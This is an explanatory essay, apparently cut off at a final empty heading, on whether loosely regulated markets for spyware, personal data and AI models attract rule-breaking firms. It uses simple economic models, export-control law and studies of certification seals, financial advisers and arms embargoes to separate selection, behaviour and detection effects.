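# Do loosely regulated markets for spyware, personal data and AI models attract rule-breaking firms?

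## The question and three possible answers

Spyware is software that gives someone covert remote access to another person's phone or computer. Some large states write their own, but most governments depend on private companies for it. Other companies sell records of where people go and what they buy, or distribute AI models that run without the safeguards of the big providers' services. These trades have many lawful customers, but their products can also help buyers do serious harm. Governments regulate them unevenly, and a common worry is that weak rules attract the firms most willing to break rules.

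In December 2013, the states of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on export controls for sensitive goods, extended their controls to "intrusion software", the kind of code on which spyware depends (Carnegie Endowment, 2015). *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025) notes that the spyware firm FinFisher reportedly moved this work to countries outside the agreement, while other spyware firms stayed and tried to comply. Weakly regulated places may attract rule-breaking firms, but a single move, known from a campaign group's post and a Swiss newspaper story, cannot show that they do. Weak rules might instead make ordinary firms behave worse, or the worst firms might simply be the ones that outsiders notice.

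### Terms

A capability market is a market in tools, data or services that let buyers do harm they could not easily do alone. The definition depends on what the purchase makes possible, regardless of what most customers do with it. The market for phone-hacking tools is therefore a capability market, even though governments regard the tools as necessary for national security.

Such a market is loosely regulated if it has no rule, if nobody enforces the rule, or if a firm can escape the rule by moving or by selling through another country. American officials who control advanced computer chips worry about this kind of escape. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, extended its licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil in a rule titled *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. The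 bureau cited a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there, meaning that chips might be sent on to users whom US rules exclude. A firm is jurisdiction shopping when it chooses where to register, produce or sell in order to face weaker rules. The campaign group Privacy International wrote in *Surveillance companies ditch Switzerland, but further action needed* that a company "can choose where to source and export its goods from."

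A rule-breaking firm is one that has demonstrably broken a law, a licence condition or a binding order. A firm that legally sells to an abusive customer does not qualify. The Greek government, for example, has admitted that it licensed the spyware group Intellexa to export its Predator product to Madagascar. Bromley and Maletta cite this among the cases for which critics fault EU governments. If the licence covered the sale, the exporter broke no export rule, regardless of what the buyer did with the product. Such a sale may do as much harm as an illegal one, but the remedy lies with the people who write and apply the licensing criteria. Treating legal sales as violations would wrongly identify firms as rule-breaking in every country with generous licensing.

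Under the strict definition, a country with no spyware law will record no breaches of spyware law, because a firm cannot break a rule that does not exist. To learn whether such a country attracts rule-breakers, a researcher has to look at what its firms did elsewhere, or at offences against laws that apply to everyone, such as those on fraud or unauthorised access to computers.

### Selection, behaviour and detection

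A selection effect occurs when a market has more rule-breakers because firms more willing to break rules enter it, move to it or stay in it. A behaviour effect occurs when the same firms break rules more often in that market. A detection effect occurs when the market looks worse or better because rule-breaking there is more or less likely to be discovered.

A little arithmetic keeps them apart. Let *N* be the number of firms in a market and *s* the share of them that are ready to break rules when it pays. Let *a* be the share of those ready firms that actually offend in a given year, *c* the share of all the other firms that offend, and *d* the share of offenders that anyone catches. The number of known offenders is then

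*N* × [*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *c*] × *d*.

Selection raises *s*. Worse behaviour raises *a* or *c*. Detection changes *d* and nothing else.

In an invented market of 100 firms under strict rules, 20 firms are ready to offend and half of those do, while the other 80 comply. Inspectors catch one offender in five, so the public hears of two. A second market of the same size has looser rules and four known offenders. Any of three differences could produce that count. The second market may contain 40 ready firms instead of 20, it may contain the same 20 while one in eight of the ordinary firms also offends, or its firms may be no worse and its inspectors may catch two offenders in five. Weaker inspection could also hide a real difference. If the looser market has twice as many offenders as the strict one but its inspectors catch only one in ten, both markets have two known offenders. This is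 plausible, since a government that writes weak rules may well spend little on inspection too.

Counts alone therefore tell us very little, and the most useful addition is each firm's record before it entered the market. If selection explains the pattern, firms that enter the loose market should already have worse records than comparable firms that stayed out, such as earlier convictions, revoked licences, or penalties in another country or trade. If the market changes behaviour, entrants' earlier records should look ordinary, and the violations should begin after they arrive. If the explanation is detection, there should also be no real difference in past conduct, but the records can still differ, because a firm from a closely inspected country will have a longer record than an equally bad firm from a country with no inspections. A fair comparison therefore needs firms that faced similar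 scrutiny beforehand.

A second test is what happens when a government tightens the rules. If selection is at work, the firms more willing to break rules leave or close, and the rest carry on much as before. If the rules affect behaviour, the same firms stay and change their conduct. If only detection differs, conduct stays the same and the number of known cases changes with the inspectors' powers and budgets. FinFisher's reported move looks like selection and fits jurisdiction shopping, but a firm with a clean record might also move to avoid paperwork and delay. The decisive evidence would be whether the firms that left had worse earlier records than the firms that stayed.

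Enforcement counts can help distinguish between selection, behaviour and detection effects once they are broken down. Under a selection effect, offences should be concentrated among recent arrivals and firms with previous offences. Under a behaviour effect, they should be spread across old and new firms alike. Under a detection effect, more cases should appear where inspectors or journalists are more active, and the difference between markets should shrink when measured in cases per inspection. Random audits provide the best evidence because firms are not selected in response to tip-offs or scandals.

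Good data of this kind are scarce in the surveillance trade. Bromley and Maletta warn that their survey of surveillance manufacturers is probably biased, because more sources cover firms in Europe and North America than firms in China and Russia. Suspicions also often go unproven. In 2014 the Swiss authorities referred NeoSoft, a seller of phone-monitoring equipment, for prosecution over export licensing. According to Privacy International's *Swiss moves to curb surveillance exports an example to the EU*, the case collapsed because the prosecutor could not prove that the firm had trained officers of a Bangladeshi police unit, although their visa applications gave training as the purpose of the trip. Under the definition above, that case does not make NeoSoft a rule-breaking firm, but a count of convictions cannot show whether it was innocent or merely hard to convict.

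Each effect calls for a different remedy. If the problem is selection, a government should screen entrants by checking the owners, their previous companies and their records before letting them register or sell. Screening does little against a behaviour effect, because the firms that will later offend have clean records when they enter. In that case, a government should spend on audits, licence conditions and penalties for conduct, although policing conduct in one country may only send a determined offender to another. If the apparent difference comes from detection, better inspection has to come first. Otherwise a government may crack down on the place with the most scandals, which may just have the best reporters, and overlook a place where offending is worse but less often reported.

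The effects can also occur together. A loosely regulated market might attract a few rule-breaking firms and then corrupt some of the others. The useful question is then how much each effect contributes to the rule-breaking.

### The legal tools

The Wassenaar Arrangement dates from 1996 and has 42 participating states. They agree by consensus on two lists, one of munitions and one of "dual-use" goods and technologies (items with both civilian and military uses), and each state controls exports of the listed items under its own law. The 2013 addition covers certain systems for generating, delivering or controlling intrusion software, which the list defines as software specially designed to evade monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections in order to extract or alter data. A product that does a similar job but doesn't meet the technical description can fall outside the control. According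 to the Arrangement, each state alone decides whether to allow or deny a transfer. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023) notes that the Arrangement has no "no undercut" rule, so one member may approve a sale that another has refused. A firm can therefore look for a more permissive licensing state among members as well as non-members. Some non-members also apply the controls. Israel uses the Wassenaar dual-use list, and Bromley and Brockmann (2026), in *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls*, count at least 22 states beyond Wassenaar and the EU that use one of the two lists.

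An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item to a named foreign buyer. The exporter describes the item, its quantity, value and performance, and names the purchaser, the final user and the intended use. Officials weigh the risks and then approve, refuse or attach conditions, such as limits on who may operate the system after delivery. They can refuse only on grounds set out in law. Privacy International reports that, until a reform in 2015, the Swiss authority maintained that it had no explicit power to refuse surveillance exports over human rights. Licensing also suits physical goods better than software. States disagree about who the exporter is when a customer uses spyware on a remote server, and about whether access without a download counts as an export. A hacker-for-hire who breaks into an account for a foreign client may not send any controlled item across a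 border.

The EU dual-use regulation, which took its current form in 2021, is directly binding in every member state, but national authorities issue the licences. It incorporates the Wassenaar lists and adds a "catch-all" control, Article 5, for unlisted surveillance items that may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. An authority can trigger the control by telling an exporter that it needs a licence. An exporter must also notify the authority if it is aware of such an intended use "according to its due diligence findings", a wording that tends to favour firms that do less checking. As of March 2026, Bromley and Brockmann had found no report of either route being used. Sales between member states are also less tightly controlled, because the listed spyware categories are not in the annex of especially sensitive items that need a licence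 even within the EU.

The US Entity List restricts what a foreign firm can buy, but not what it sells. Anyone sending a listed party US goods or technology covered by the listing needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security. When the bureau listed the Israeli spyware makers NSO Group and Candiru in November 2021, it set a "presumption of denial", meaning it would probably refuse licence applications, according to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021). In July 2023 it added four companies from the Intellexa and Cytrox spyware businesses, one each in Greece, Ireland, North Macedonia and Hungary. Officials can list a party without a conviction if they believe it is involved in activities against US security or foreign policy interests. The bureau has listed firms in Southeast Asia merely for posing "a significant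 risk" of involvement in chip diversion, according to Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown*. Showing that a listed firm has broken rules therefore requires other evidence of an offence.

Financial sanctions allow a government to freeze the assets of a named person or company and restrict its banking, sometimes alongside travel bans or trade prohibitions. Between March and September 2024, the US Treasury sanctioned people and companies tied to Intellexa. The EU has mostly targeted destination countries. Since 2011 it has used sanctions to restrict sales of interception equipment to countries including Iran, Belarus and Myanmar, and any member state can veto a new measure. Like an Entity List entry, a sanction reflects a government's judgement about its target and is not proof of a crime. But breaching a sanction is an offence, so a firm that demonstrably does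 so counts as a rule-breaking firm.

These tools were developed around goods and named buyers, and they suit much of what the other capability markets sell less well. A data broker is a firm that sells personal data about people with whom it has no direct relationship. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its output, are available for anyone to download and run. A fine-tuned model is an existing model that someone has trained further for a particular use, which may strengthen or weaken its safeguards. A developer can shut off access to a model that stays on its own servers, but not to copies of an open-weight model that other people already hold. The AI company Anthropic shut off access to two new models in June 2026 when the US government placed export controls on them, Techdirt reported.

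## Economic models of who enters a weakly policed market

Economists usually treat lawbreaking as a choice made by weighing expected gains against losses. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence when he expects to gain more from it than from using his time and money another way. On this view, offenders may have the same basic motives as everyone else but better criminal opportunities, worse lawful ones, or less to lose.

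A spyware maker deciding whether to sell to a buyer that the law forbids faces the same kind of comparison. It sells if

*b* > *pF* + *m* + *r*.

Here *b* is the extra profit from the sale, *p* is the chance that the authorities catch the firm, and *F* is the penalty if they do. The term *m* is the smallest sum of money that would overcome the firm's own reluctance, and *r* is the lawful business the firm can expect to lose. All amounts are in the same unit, such as millions of dollars a year.

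The average penalty per illegal sale is the chance of conviction (*p*) times the penalty (*F*). A country with severe penalties can still be loosely regulated if it rarely convicts anyone. A fine of 100 with a 1 per cent chance of conviction averages 1, while a fine of 10 with a 40 per cent chance averages 4. This average fully measures deterrence only for a firm that cares about average profit and not about risk. Becker cites studies of seven serious crimes in the United States in which the likelihood of conviction usually had more effect than the severity of the sentence. If firms respond in the same way, inspectors who raise the chance of conviction deter more than the formula implies. But those crimes included burglary and car theft, and exporters with lawyers may reason differently.

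### Two countries and a hundred firms

Suppose a strict country and a loose country have 50 firms each. In both, *m* is spread evenly from 0 to 10, *b* is 6 and *r* is 1. The expected penalty *pF* is 4 in the strict country and 1 in the loose one. A firm in the strict country sells illegally if its *m* is below 6 − 4 − 1 = 1, which is true of one firm in ten, or 5 firms. In the loose country the cut-off is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so 20 firms sell illegally. These counts include firms that are never caught.

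The two countries have identical sets of firms, so the difference between 5 and 20 is entirely a behaviour effect. The loose country has not yet attracted any firms, but someone who saw only the totals might conclude that it attracts bad ones.

If firms can now move at no cost, the 20 strict-country firms with *m* below 4 leave, because they can earn more in the loose country. The loose country then has 40 rule-breakers among 70 firms, and the strict country has none among 30.

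After the move, 57 per cent of firms in the loose country break the rules and none in the strict country do. Before it, the rates were 40 and 10 per cent, so the weak rules' effect on behaviour accounts for 30 points of the 57-point gap and selection for the other 27. Suppose instead that the loose country adopted the strict rules after the move and no firm could leave again. Then 10 of its 70 firms, or 14 per cent, would still offend, while the strict country would still have no offenders. By that measure, selection accounts for 14 points and the weak rules' effect on behaviour for 43. Researchers who separate the two effects need to say which comparison they are making.

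Total rule-breaking also rises, from 25 firms to 40. Five of the 20 movers were already offending at home and left to face a lower penalty. The other 15, with *m* between 1 and 4, had obeyed the strict rules and began to offend only after they left. This makes selection harder to detect from past records. Movers have worse records than stayers (5 offenders among 20, compared with none among 30), but most movers have clean ones. A regulator who knew of every past offence and turned away every newcomer who had committed one would still admit 15 of the 20.

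### Hidden quality and willing buyers

A market can also fill up with bad sellers because the good ones leave. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how this can happen with used cars. An owner knows whether his car is good or a "lemon", but a buyer cannot tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Suppose that quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2, that owners value a car at exactly its quality, and that buyers value it at one and a half times as much. At a price of 1, only people whose cars are worth less than 1 to them will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so buyers will not pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them, and the average car is worth about 0.56 to a buyer. The same thing happens at every price, so nobody trades, even though every car is worth more to buyers than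 to its owner.

Akerlof used the model to explain part of the economic cost of dishonesty. Sellers who pass off bad goods as good ones cheat their customers and also drive honest sellers out of business. He named several institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and the licensing of doctors and lawyers. These give buyers information about quality or a way to punish sellers who disappoint them.

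A lawful buyer of surveillance tools may be unable to tell which vendors refuse abusive customers. For example, a police force might be willing to pay 3 units more to a vendor that does, while checking customers costs the vendor 2. If half the vendors check but the force cannot tell which, it will pay any of them only 1.5 more, which does not cover the cost of checking. Careful vendors then either leave the market or stop checking.

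An abusive government wants a vendor that asks few questions, and it can usually identify one by asking for the forbidden service. To fit this case, Akerlof's model must include a buyer who can see how lax the seller is and will pay more for that laxity, and a victim who has no part in the deal. Lax vendors then prosper without deceiving their customers. Brand names and guarantees don't protect the victim, because they serve the buyer. A vendor's name may even be valuable because the vendor has never turned anyone away. Someone outside the sale therefore has to act on behalf of the person whose phone the buyer hacks.

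Even an abusive buyer needs the product to work, but he may be as unable to judge it as Akerlof's car buyers. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (Campobasso, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) examined this problem on 23 underground forums. A seller of hacking tools often cannot prove that a tool works without giving away its secret, so swindlers can offer old or useless software at low prices and drive out sellers of working tools. The researchers searched the forums for 836 aliases of indicted cybercriminals, as evidence that a forum had supported real criminal trade. They were more likely to find such evidence where administrators stayed impartial and verified sellers. The measure relies on criminal cases, so it partly reflects where police had looked. Still, the finding reverses the usual lesson about lemons, because distrust between buyers and sellers of a harmful product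 protects the public, and a better-run marketplace is more dangerous.

### Misconduct without bad character

Price competition can spread misconduct even if no firm moves and no quality is hidden. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, assumed that all business owners value ethical conduct but will pay less for it as their incomes fall. If one firm cuts costs by hiring children, it can lower its prices. Its competitors then earn less, and they must either hire children too or accept even lower profits, which may put them out of business. The practice spreads even if all the owners value ethical conduct equally.

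This lowers *m* in the entry condition. Suppose that illegal sales by some firms in the loose country reduce everyone's income enough to lower each firm's reluctance by a fifth, and the other values stay the same. A firm with an original *m* of 5 now has an *m* of 4, so the cut-off rises to an original *m* of 5. Five more firms begin to offend, although no firm has entered or left.

Shleifer also used the argument to explain why some forms of corruption spread more easily than others. If an official demands a bribe for a permit the firm is already entitled to, the firm's costs rise and it has a reason to complain. If the official takes a bribe to reduce the firm's taxes, both gain and neither will report it. Competitors who pay full taxes are then at a disadvantage. An illegal spyware sale resembles the tax bribe because the seller and the buyer both gain and stay silent, which keeps *p*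 low.

Shleifer's examples illustrate the mechanism but do not test it. Selection may also play a part in them, because owners who refuse to copy their rivals may go out of business. Firms with comfortable profits can resist for longer. Shleifer's example is Nike, which earns extra from its name and can afford to respond to protests. Over the long run, he expected competition to improve conduct by making societies richer and more willing to pay for ethical behaviour, but that does little to help a small vendor that needs a new contract this year.

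In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) find, by contrast, that competition need not weaken a supplier's incentive to behave ethically, even when customers prefer unethical suppliers, as when dictators buy weapons. More intense competition makes a scrupulous supplier lose more sales, but it also lowers prices, so each lost sale costs the supplier less profit. Under their assumptions, the two effects cancel exactly.

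To see why, let *e* be the care that a supplier takes over each unit it sells. Its best choice satisfies

*w* × *H′*(*e*) = *K′*(*e*) + *D′*(*e*).

The left side is the weight *w* that the supplier gives to society's interests, multiplied by the social benefit per unit of taking slightly more care. The right side is the extra cost of that care plus the price cut needed to keep customers who dislike it. All these amounts are per unit, so the equation doesn't depend on the number of units sold or, therefore, on the intensity of competition. This result holds only if prices can adjust freely, the cost of care grows in proportion to output, and suppliers' concern about harm grows in proportion to how much they sell.

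Dewatripont and Tirole disagree with Shleifer mainly about whether scruples are a luxury. They hold *w* constant, while owners in Shleifer's account in effect reduce it when they become poorer. Both positions seem plausible, and the right one may depend on how close a firm is to failure.

Dewatripont and Tirole's result does not hold when suppliers differ greatly in their scruples. A very scrupulous firm may have to sell below cost to keep customers who prefer its rivals. Because it cannot do that indefinitely, it lowers its standards, and under very intense competition every supplier's conduct approaches that of the least ethical profit-making firm. In a market of only non-profit suppliers, the entry of a single profit-making firm can be enough to cause this decline. It is then hard to separate the effect of which firms enter from the effect of how firms behave, because one unscrupulous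 entrant changes what all the others do.

Firms may also tell themselves that if they refuse a sale, someone else will make it. Dewatripont and Tirole discuss an experiment by Falk and colleagues in which participants could give up 10 euros to save a mouse. Many more people kept the money when the mouse would survive only if all eight members of a group gave up theirs. A vendor whose competitors are willing to make the sale is in a similar position.

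The number of competitors, though, may not be enough to predict misconduct. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis 2023) models financial firms that risk losing future profits if their wrongdoing is discovered. When new competitors sell a near-identical product, prices fall, firms have less future profit to protect, and misconduct increases. In a niche market, where some customers strongly prefer one firm's product, that firm may respond to new competitors by raising its price. It then has more to lose on each sale, and misconduct falls. These results apply to wrongdoing that people consider calmly. When wrongdoing provokes strong emotion, a market of many small firms has no misconduct, because none of them can earn enough to outweigh the distress. If the model carries over to capability markets, competition should increase misconduct more among sellers of interchangeable bulk data than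 among the few firms that can break into the latest phones.

### Reasons to obey the law or stay put

Firms may have commercial reasons to follow even weak rules, so such rules do not guarantee widespread rule-breaking. In the worked example, raising *r* from 1 to 5 would end illegal sales in both countries without adding inspectors. A company with large government contracts may well have that much to lose, but a new company with one product may not. Weakly policed markets may therefore attract firms with little lawful business rather than firms with few scruples, and outsiders can find it hard to tell the two apart.

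DellaVigna and La Ferrara (2009), in *Detecting Illegal Arms Trade*, built a model of arms makers on this idea and tested it with share prices. If fighting worsens in a country under a UN arms embargo, a company that sells there illegally should benefit from the extra demand. A company waiting to resume lawful sales should suffer, because the embargo will probably last longer. The researchers examined 18 sudden changes in conflict intensity across eight embargoed countries. When conflict worsened, shares in companies based in low-corruption countries fell by 0.4 percentage points over three days, after allowing for normal market movements. Shares in companies based in high-corruption countries rose by more than 1 per cent. The researchers estimated the median firm's profit from embargo-breaking, which corresponds roughly to *b*, at $1 million to $3 million a year.

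This evidence is indirect and depends on some investors knowing about the illegal sales. It also cannot distinguish a company that breaks an embargo itself from one that sells to an intermediary who does. But the fall in the first group's shares suggests that those companies were losing business because of the embargoes, which would be odd if they were ignoring them.

Reputation protects people less when they are not a firm's customers or investors. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied listed companies that British financial regulators had punished. At the time, the regulators normally made a single announcement, after the case was over and the penalty was known, so the fall in the share price could be compared directly with the fine. On average, the reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine, but companies suffered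 it only when they had wronged their own customers or investors. When the victims were outsiders, as in money laundering, the announcement had no effect on the share price.

People whose phones a government hacks, or whose movements a data broker sells, are outsiders in this sense. Harm to them may do little to raise *r* unless a lawful customer, bank or investor punishes the seller on their behalf. In a column for VoxEU, the same three researchers concluded that official penalties should be much greater for wrongs against third parties. In the entry condition, *F* must be higher to make up for a low *r*.

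Some buyers have their own reasons to pay for legality. A police force may need evidence that will survive a challenge in court, and a minister may want to avoid a scandal. Employees and investors can exert similar pressure if they accept lower pay or returns from a firm that behaves well. According to Dewatripont and Tirole, this pressure still works when competition has weakened suppliers' own scruples, because it changes the costs of every supplier, including the least scrupulous.

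A firm that relocates may have to replace engineers who will not move, find a new bank and reassure its existing customers. If these costs were equivalent to 2 a year in the worked example, 10 firms would leave the strict country instead of 20. If they were above 3, none would leave.

A licence can have an even larger effect. Suppose the strict country offers a licence that brings in 3 a year from customers who insist on lawful suppliers, and a firm loses it by breaking the rules or leaving. If firms can move freely, each can earn 3 by obeying the law in the strict country or 4 − *m* by breaking it in the loose one. Of the 100 firms in the two countries, only the 10 with *m* below 1 choose to break the law. The other 90 end up in the strict country, including 45 that started in the loose one.

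| Assumption | Rule-breakers in strict country | Rule-breakers in loose country | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No firm can move | 5 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 25 |
| Moving is free | 0 of 30 | 40 of 70 | 40 |
| Moving costs 2 a year | 0 of 40 | 30 of 60 | 30 |
| Moving is free and the strict country's licence is worth 3 a year | 0 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 10 |

The licence works this way only if customers value it and officials withdraw it from firms that misbehave. If officials approve nearly every sale, as critics say some EU governments do, a firm can keep both its licence and its abusive customers.

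### The average firm and the total harm

With the valuable licence, every firm left in the loose country breaks the rules, up from 57 per cent under free movement alone, but the total number of rule-breakers falls from 40 to 10. Anyone who ranked countries by their share of rule-breaking firms would report that the loose country had become much worse and miss the overall improvement.

A stricter rule can have the same effect within one country. When no firm can move, 20 firms sell illegally in the loose country. Suppose each makes one sale that causes harm of 10 − *m*, since less reluctant firms accept worse customers. The average harm is then 8 and the total is 160. If the government raises the expected penalty from 1 to 4, only the 5 firms with *m* below 1 continue to sell. These firms do more harm on average, 9.5 per sale, but total harm to the public falls to 47.5.

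That calculation assumes that the other 15 firms' customers stop buying, but they may turn to the 5 firms that remain. If those firms took on 12 or more of the 15 lost sales, at the same average harm of 9.5 per sale, total harm would be higher than before. In DellaVigna and La Ferrara's model, firms willing to break an embargo earn more while it lasts because more cautious competitors have withdrawn. The effect of a stricter rule therefore depends on how quickly the remaining sellers can expand and how easily new ones can enter.

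Strict rules can also raise the proportion of rule-breakers in a market by driving out honest firms. Suppose that 20 of a market's 50 firms break the rules. Tighter enforcement cuts that number to 5, but the paperwork persuades 25 of the 30 law-abiding firms to close. Rule-breakers now make up half of the remaining 10 firms, up from 40 per cent. The rule reduces the number of offenders, but it also harms lawful customers by leaving them far fewer suppliers to choose from.

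Trade may also shift to a neighbouring country. Bove and Bohmelt (2021), in *Arms imports in the wake of embargoes*, found that arms imports systematically rise in countries near a conflict state under embargo. They argue that exporters may be sending weapons to these neighbours because they are easier to smuggle across the border from there. In 2005 the UN accused Rwanda and Uganda of routinely violating the embargo on the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which both governments denied. Countries next to a war may also buy weapons to defend themselves, so a rise in imports does not prove smuggling. But if some of the weapons do cross the border, the embargo has cut the embargoed country's supply by less than the fall in direct shipments.

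## Studies of certification, financial advice and public service

Testing these models requires records on every firm in a market, including those that have never been in trouble. Nobody has such records for spyware. The best-known vendors are those that journalists, courts or sanctions officials have exposed, and it is hard to say how they compare with the rest. Some ordinary trades have much better records. In the United States, anyone can look up a stockbroker's career and disciplinary history, and researchers have obtained the results of millions of vehicle exhaust tests, passes as well as failures. These trades are far less dangerous than phone hacking, but their records can show whether selection and behaviour effects occur, and sometimes how large they are.

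### An easy seal of approval

In the 2000s a website could pay an organisation called TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year for a seal certifying its privacy practices. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments and had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without the seal, using safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the junk mail the address then received. It also installed each site's downloads on a separate virtual computer to check for harmful programs.

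Of the 924 certified sites, 50 were untrustworthy by this measure, or 5.4 per cent. Among about 528,000 uncertified sites the rate was 2.5 per cent. A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if

*P*(seal | trustworthy) > *P*(seal | untrustworthy),

that is, if good sites are more likely than bad ones to have it. In Edelman's data, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. A visitor who understood this would have trusted a site less on seeing the seal.

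Certified sites also tend to be more complex, which gives them more ways to fail an automated test. When Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, the association was weaker but still statistically significant. A rival seal, BBBOnLine, required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 of its 287 sites were untrustworthy. This is consistent with strict entry rules keeping bad sites out, but three failures are too few to rule out chance, and the estimate for complex sites had the opposite sign. BBBOnLine also attracted few members and eventually closed to new applicants.

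The main weakness is that Edelman could not observe how sites behaved before they were certified. Bad sites may have sought the seal (selection), or sites may have become careless once they had it (a behaviour effect). None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe had certified by January 1998 was rated untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 on its list in January 2006, which suggests that later entrants were worse. However, he applied recent ratings to the old membership lists, so the comparison assumes that sites had not changed. Edelman also sat on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, which penalised some practices that TRUSTe allowed, such as sending large amounts of email. A site rated untrustworthy had therefore not necessarily broken TRUSTe's rules or the law.

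TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion of an earlier version of the study, replying that 12 per cent of applicants did not earn certification and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, because a certifier that rejects one applicant in eight can still have worse members than average if its applicants are bad enough. Voluntary codes for spyware firms could have the same problem if joining is easy and customers value membership.

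### Brokers with misconduct records

Most American stockbrokers must register with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body authorised by Congress to supervise them. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used FINRA's public database to follow about 1.2 million financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. Their measure of misconduct includes regulatory and criminal penalties, civil judgments, dismissals after allegations, and customer disputes that ended in a settlement or award. This is broader than proven rule-breaking, since a firm may settle a complaint without admitting wrongdoing. About 7.3 per cent of advisers had such a record, and 0.6 per cent acquired a new one in a typical year.

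If misconduct records were simply bad luck, few advisers would have two. The researchers could observe an adviser for an average of 3.6 more years after a first offence, so the chance of a second would be about

1 − (1 − 0.006)^3.6 = 2.1 per cent.

Among current advisers with a record of misconduct, 27 per cent had offended more than once. Past offenders were about five times as likely as the average adviser to offend in a given year, and the difference persisted among advisers at the same firm in the same county and year. Some advisers therefore seem more willing to offend than others, which a selection effect requires.

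Employers do react to misconduct. In the year after it, 48 per cent of advisers left their firm, compared with 19 per cent of other advisers. But 44 per cent of those who left found another job in the industry within a year, compared with 52 per cent of leavers without recent misconduct. Their new firms tended to be smaller, paid almost $15,000 a year less, and employed more people with misconduct records. Firms with more misconduct were also less likely to dismiss someone for a new offence.

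Advisers with clean records who change jobs may be unusual, perhaps because better firms recruited them. Egan and colleagues therefore looked at firms that had closed, merged or reorganised, where everyone needed a new job. Advisers with recent misconduct still moved to firms whose misconduct rates were 0.34 percentage points higher. This is good evidence that offenders and tolerant employers find each other, even under the same regulator.

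All these figures cover only detected misconduct. Firms serving ordinary households had worse records than other firms, which could mean that their customers complain more. Egan and colleagues checked this by separating cases started by customers from those started by employers or regulators, and found the pattern in both. Using FINRA records, Honda (2025) found that the delay between the start of misconduct and its discovery varies widely. Investors reacted much faster during market downturns, when large losses gave them a reason to blame their advisers. A rise in cases during a downturn may therefore include older misconduct that would otherwise have stayed hidden for longer.

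A broker can also leave FINRA's supervision and continue advising clients under a different regulator. Insurance agents, for example, answer to state regulators, and some of the products they sell closely resemble investments. No national website shows the public insurance agents' misconduct records. The share of agents that regulators take action against each year ranges from one in 1,000 in some states to one in 100 in others. Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2022), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct*, matched FINRA's records with those of the other regulators to find out where brokers went after leaving FINRA's supervision.

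Between 2010 and 2020, 395,887 people left FINRA's supervision, and about a third of them remained in financial services under another regulator. Of the 50,777 who continued in insurance, 11.9 per cent had a record of serious misconduct, which excludes customer settlements, compared with 4.6 per cent of FINRA brokers. The chance that an adviser held an insurance licence rose from 22 to 34 per cent in the year after a first serious offence, while the chance of being registered as an investment adviser barely changed.

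More than 90 per cent of the people who left FINRA but stayed in finance already had the other licence. Most of them did not have to move or persuade a new regulator to accept them, so switching took almost no effort. Some had to leave because FINRA had barred them. In either case, they kept working in finance under looser supervision.

Honigsberg and colleagues also measured how often people acquired new misconduct records:

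| Current position | New misconduct per year, no earlier serious record | New misconduct per year, earlier serious record |
|---|---|---|
| Still a FINRA broker | 0.36% | 2.00% |
| Left FINRA, now an investment adviser | 0.25% | 2.32% |
| Left FINRA, now an insurance agent | 0.24% | 2.64% |

These figures can be used to separate the effect of selection from that of behaviour. Given each group's mix of clean and serious records, about 44 in every 10,000 FINRA brokers would acquire a new misconduct record each year, compared with 53 in every 10,000 former brokers now in insurance. If the former brokers kept their own mix of records but offended at the rates of current FINRA brokers, the number would be 55. On this calculation, the difference comes entirely from who moved. The calculation is approximate because the misconduct rates and the shares with serious records cover slightly different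 groups.

However, weaker detection could be hiding a behaviour effect. Honigsberg and colleagues obtained insurance misconduct data from only 13 states, which covered regulators' actions but not customers' complaints. FINRA keeps jurisdiction over former brokers for at least two years, and the researchers found similar trends within that period alone. But if an agent with a clean record began to mislead customers in the third year, the misconduct might well not appear in the data.

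FINRA's proposals in 2018 and 2019 to push brokers with bad records out of the industry provide a more direct test. *Regulatory Leakage Among Financial Advisors* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2025) found that the proposals caused thousands of high-risk brokers to leave FINRA's supervision, but that 98 per cent of them are now registered as insurance agents. More than 90 per cent of the former brokers in insurance can sell annuities, which pay a regular income and are often used in retirement planning, so many have probably not moved to less risky work. Those with earlier misconduct also continued to have higher misconduct rates.

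Selection would produce this pattern when one authority tightens its rules and a neighbouring one does not. FINRA's measures may have protected customers of the firms it supervises, but they sent the people it was most worried about to regulators who watch less closely. The measures would have looked successful in a study that counted only FINRA brokers, because it would have left out the people who moved.

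### When firms did not choose their regulator

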